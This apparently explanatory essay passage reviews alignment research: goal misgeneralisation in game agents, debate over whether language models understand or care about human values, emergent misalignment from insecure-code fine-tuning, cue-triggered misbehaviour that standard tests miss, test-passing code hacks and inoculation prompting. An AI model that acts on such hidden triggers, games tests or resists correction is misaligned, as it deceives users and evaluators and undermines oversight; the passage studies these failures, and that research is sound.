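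The unintended behaviour was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese. Yudkowsky's first premise concerns rules that fit the training set equally well. This result goes slightly further, since an agent may also keep a rule that fits less well than the intended one if its inductive bias favours that rule strongly enough.

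Both remedies required people to know which feature to vary. The researchers knew that position was the problem because they had created that problem themselves, much as Ribeiro's team had deliberately used pictures of wolves in snow. The experiments therefore show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it happens by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general result that an agent trained in an environment that fits two substantially different goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. Like the count of rules that fit the photographs, this result does not establish how likely the failure is.

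### Turner's smiling-face test

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so their training is far more varied than any game agent's. In his 2024 comment on *Magical Categories*, Alex Turner used one to test the essay's main example. Yudkowsky had written that a person who sees a tiny molecular smiley face knows at once that it should not count as a smile, and that this judgement depends on the person's "complicated values". Turner bet that a language model would also judge the example correctly, and reported that the one he tested did.

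This was an informal check on a single example, and the answer may have been in the model's training data, since Yudkowsky's essay had by then been on the web for sixteen years. Still, it is the kind of result Hibbard had predicted for a capable machine. A learner trained on only three smiles and eight other items cannot rule out the molecular face, whereas one trained on a large share of what people have written has a great deal of evidence about what they mean by happiness.

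One reader replied that Yudkowsky would have expected this answer, because developers train language models to give answers that human raters score highly, and a model too weak to interfere with the scoring can do well only by saying what people approve of. Another reader pointed out that this reply assumes the model seeks high scores, and that Turner has argued at length that today's training does not produce such models. A third thought that a model that can tell which answers people will rate highly must already have learned the simpler category of making people smile.

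Turner's test is good evidence about what the model has learned to recognise, because a model that had learned to count anything smile-shaped as a smile would probably have failed. It is almost no evidence about what the model would pursue. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model that wants what people want would reject the molecular face 99 times in 100, and that a model that merely predicts people's approval would do so 98 times in 100. If both kinds seem equally likely beforehand, one correct answer raises the probability of the first kind from 50 per cent to only about 50.3.

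### What the 2008 essay claimed

The importance of Turner's result depends partly on what Yudkowsky had said would be difficult. In *Magical Categories*, he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and contrasted this with the novice's idea that designers must force an AI to act against its own desires. He said designers have to communicate the boundary of a category such as "good", which "can't be fully delineated in any training data". On a plain reading, he was claiming that the concept is hard to convey. A model that draws the boundary where people do is evidence against that claim, at least for cases that people have thought of.

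Other passages in the essay narrow the claim. Yudkowsky mocks a recipe in which someone trains a network on a few good and bad things and then says, "Hook that up to an expected utility maximizer and you're done!" The learned category becomes the machine's aim, so if the category is wrong, the machine pursues the wrong thing, whatever else it may know. His example of the wired faces also shows that he did not think a correct concept would be enough. He also did not claim that a superintelligence would be unable to predict what people would say about a molecular smiley face.

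He did think that most of the borderline cases are ones nobody has imagined, and that people would need moral arguments to settle them. Turner's question does not test that claim, because by 2024 the molecular smiley face was a familiar case with an agreed answer.

### Knowing and caring

Matthew Barnett made the fullest case that language models should have changed minds at Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 he argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the debate had overlooked a problem between getting a machine to understand human values and getting it to care about them. Designers also need an explicit function they can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. A machine might understand people perfectly and still not provide this, because it could lie or stay silent.

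Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, came close to providing such a function. A person can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer, and it generally does what its user means rather than what they literally say. He granted that this does not make a machine care about the answers, but maintained that people at the institute had expected both judging outcomes and following a user's intent to be hard. His evidence included a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey orders it to fill a cauldron, a fairly realistic picture of AI.

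In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. His concern was how to get anything at all into an AI's preferences. He thought this task was already unreliable, and that the complexity of human values makes it harder because designers have to transfer a lot of information without error. He said better prediction helps about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual-motion machine. He conceded that he had not expected anything like GPT-4, and said this was why he had not worded his older explanations to guard against this misreading. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he had not made.

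Soares objected to the standard Barnett was using. He wrote that the hard part was finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful machine pursues them as far as it can, and was never working out that someone should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when the car has a flat tyre. He proposed training a model only on writing from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do, which would also address the worry that models have read the answers. Soares did not expect the model to arrive unaided at indirect proposals, such as having the machine work out what people would want after long reflection. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the main difficulty.

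Rob Bensinger asked how a good language model would help anyone control a superintelligence. He agreed that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such fluent models so early, but denied that fluency solved a major part of the problem. Another participant remarked that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes AI safe. The best answer was that a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks context and may be far less intelligent than the machine, whereas designers could build a language model into the machine and consult it at every step.

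Machines came to understand language surprisingly early, and this matters more than either side's choice of words. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were true, designers would get a machine that understood them only when it was almost too late to make use of it. They have had such machines for several years, so they have time to experiment with a learned judge of outcomes while it is still weak enough to correct.

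The dispute extended to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish can be granted by throwing her out. Yudkowsky wrote in a later note that the essay is about what people would have to get an AI to want, which agrees with his 2023 reply. One reviewer of Barnett's post found the note implausible and thought the essay was obviously a parable about AI. The 2008 chapter supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point, since it says that a machine could discover facts its makers had wrong. But Barnett is right that the early essays also treated specifying human values as a serious obstacle, and that language models have made part of this task look easier.

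The remaining disagreement is about whether a model that behaves well has good aims or only knows what people approve of. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as a person's would. He does not think this proves that AI smarter than people will be easy to align. Another participant asked what evidence could show that a model predicts human preferences without having them. Experiments that change a model's behaviour through further training offer a partial answer, because they reveal whether its good behaviour is as stable as its knowledge.

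### Insecure code and broader harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned a language model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each example a user asked for help with Python code, and the answer contained a security flaw without any warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it.

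In a control version of the training data, users said they wanted the insecure code for educational purposes. The original study did not find broad misalignment in models trained on this version. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples, the model showed significant misalignment if the test questions included a cue from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

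Betley's result fits the idea of underdetermination. The insecure examples are consistent with both "write flawed code when someone asks for Python" and "harm the user", and training strengthened something closer to the second. The educational framing makes harmful intent a much poorer explanation of the same kind of code. Unlike the Army's researchers in the tank story, who had labelled their pictures correctly, Betley's team deliberately trained the model to do something bad.

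The size of the effect varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on the paper's own benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Results across other models were inconsistent, and the paper cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. The original contrast between insecure code and the educational control may not always hold either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.3 per cent after insecure code and 4.5 to 8 per cent after the educational version. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so these results do not show that the educational framing made misalignment worse.

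### Misalignment that the usual questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether harmless training data can fix the problem. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked the models a standard set of open-ended questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure training examples.

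| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only with the ordinary format would have concluded that the mixture had almost removed the problem. Of the language-model experiments, this one comes closest to silent divergence, a mismatch that no test during development reveals. In the tank story, the Army's network failed on pictures unlike its training set, whereas these models misbehave when a question resembles part of their training data. In both cases, the usual tests happen to leave out the inputs that would expose the fault.

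In another experiment, the same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. On a standard test of truthfulness that did not mention the sea, it did as well as the original model. It had evidently kept its general competence while its conduct changed, much as the CoinRun agent kept its skills. The results show that good answers to one set of questions don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They don't prove that a model can know human values without caring about them, since the truthfulness test covers facts rather than morals.

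Researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterward, the models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code.

### The same answers with a different instruction

Two papers from October 2025 describe inoculation prompting, which changes what a model learns without changing the answers in its training data. For *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the solutions to a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on them. When the team added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model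 learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The researchers think the instruction works by making the unwanted habit unsurprising. A model told to speak Spanish can produce Spanish answers without changing its general behaviour, so training puts less pressure on it to change. The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. When the insecure-code examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the trained model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave harmful answers on other subjects. A more detailed instruction, which said that the model's code often contained a subtle error, also worked. A similarly worded instruction that left out the error had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think the educational framing in Betley's experiment worked for the same reason.

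Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the idea to discourage a model from learning to write code that passes the test cases it has seen but fails on other inputs. They changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for such code, and the model was less likely to learn to write it as a general habit. Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to work better during training.

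These results are consistent with Yudkowsky's example of two designers who supplied identical files and so had to get the same rule. Here the files contain the same answers but differ in the instruction, which adds information about how to interpret those answers. Yudkowsky thought that designers would have to put the missing information into the AI's starting state. Inoculation supplies some of it more easily, though it relies on the model having already learned what words such as "malicious" mean.

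Designers still need some idea of what might go wrong. The general instruction about malice worked on three sets of examples, including one in which the answers merely expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. But describing the wrong fault has little effect, and the suppressed behaviour can return. Tan and colleagues found that prompting an inoculated model with "You write secure code" could still bring out broadly harmful answers, a result they could not explain. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself became a trigger for misbehaviour.

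### Predicting how trained values spread

The experiments described so far trained models on bad or arbitrary behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked what happens when developers train a model on a good value. They drew 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They then trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how training on each one affected all 66. The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

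Let *a* be how well a model's choices fit a certain value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a′* how well they fit it afterwards. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

For example, if training on honesty raised a model's score for kindness from 0.6 to 0.8, it would close half of the remaining gap, so G would be 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would give a G of −0.5.

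Training on a value consistently made models follow that value more closely, but the effects on other values were hard to predict. When the researchers predicted them from how similar the written descriptions of two values were, the rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order. Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the values raised the correlation to 0.45. A method of this type could have reached at most about 0.89.

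This measures the gap that concerned Yudkowsky, between what designers say they want and what training changes. A designer who judges from their descriptions that two values belong together has almost no basis for predicting that training on one will strengthen the other. But the correlation of 0.45 shows that the side effects are not arbitrary. The researchers found that different models represent these values in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84, so people may be able to study the inductive bias that determines how a value spreads, and partly predict it before training begins.

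### Machines that people could still retrain

The researchers kept control of all these systems. According to premise 5, an AI's own growth in power changes its conditions, but in CoinRun the researchers moved the coin, and in the language-model experiments they changed the questions. They could come closer to testing the premise by giving an agent with a slightly wrong aim more and more options and seeing whether it abandons useful behaviour once it has a better way to satisfy that aim. A game that its designers could restart at any time would be enough for this.

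Premise 6 is harder to test. The CoinRun agent could not stop anyone from adding levels with the coin in a new place, and the models trained on insecure code could not refuse further training. Harmful answers to set questions also do not show that a model would try to prevent its own correction, or that it would succeed. None of these experiments involved a system that people could no longer correct, so the failures and successful repairs cannot establish what would happen with such a system.
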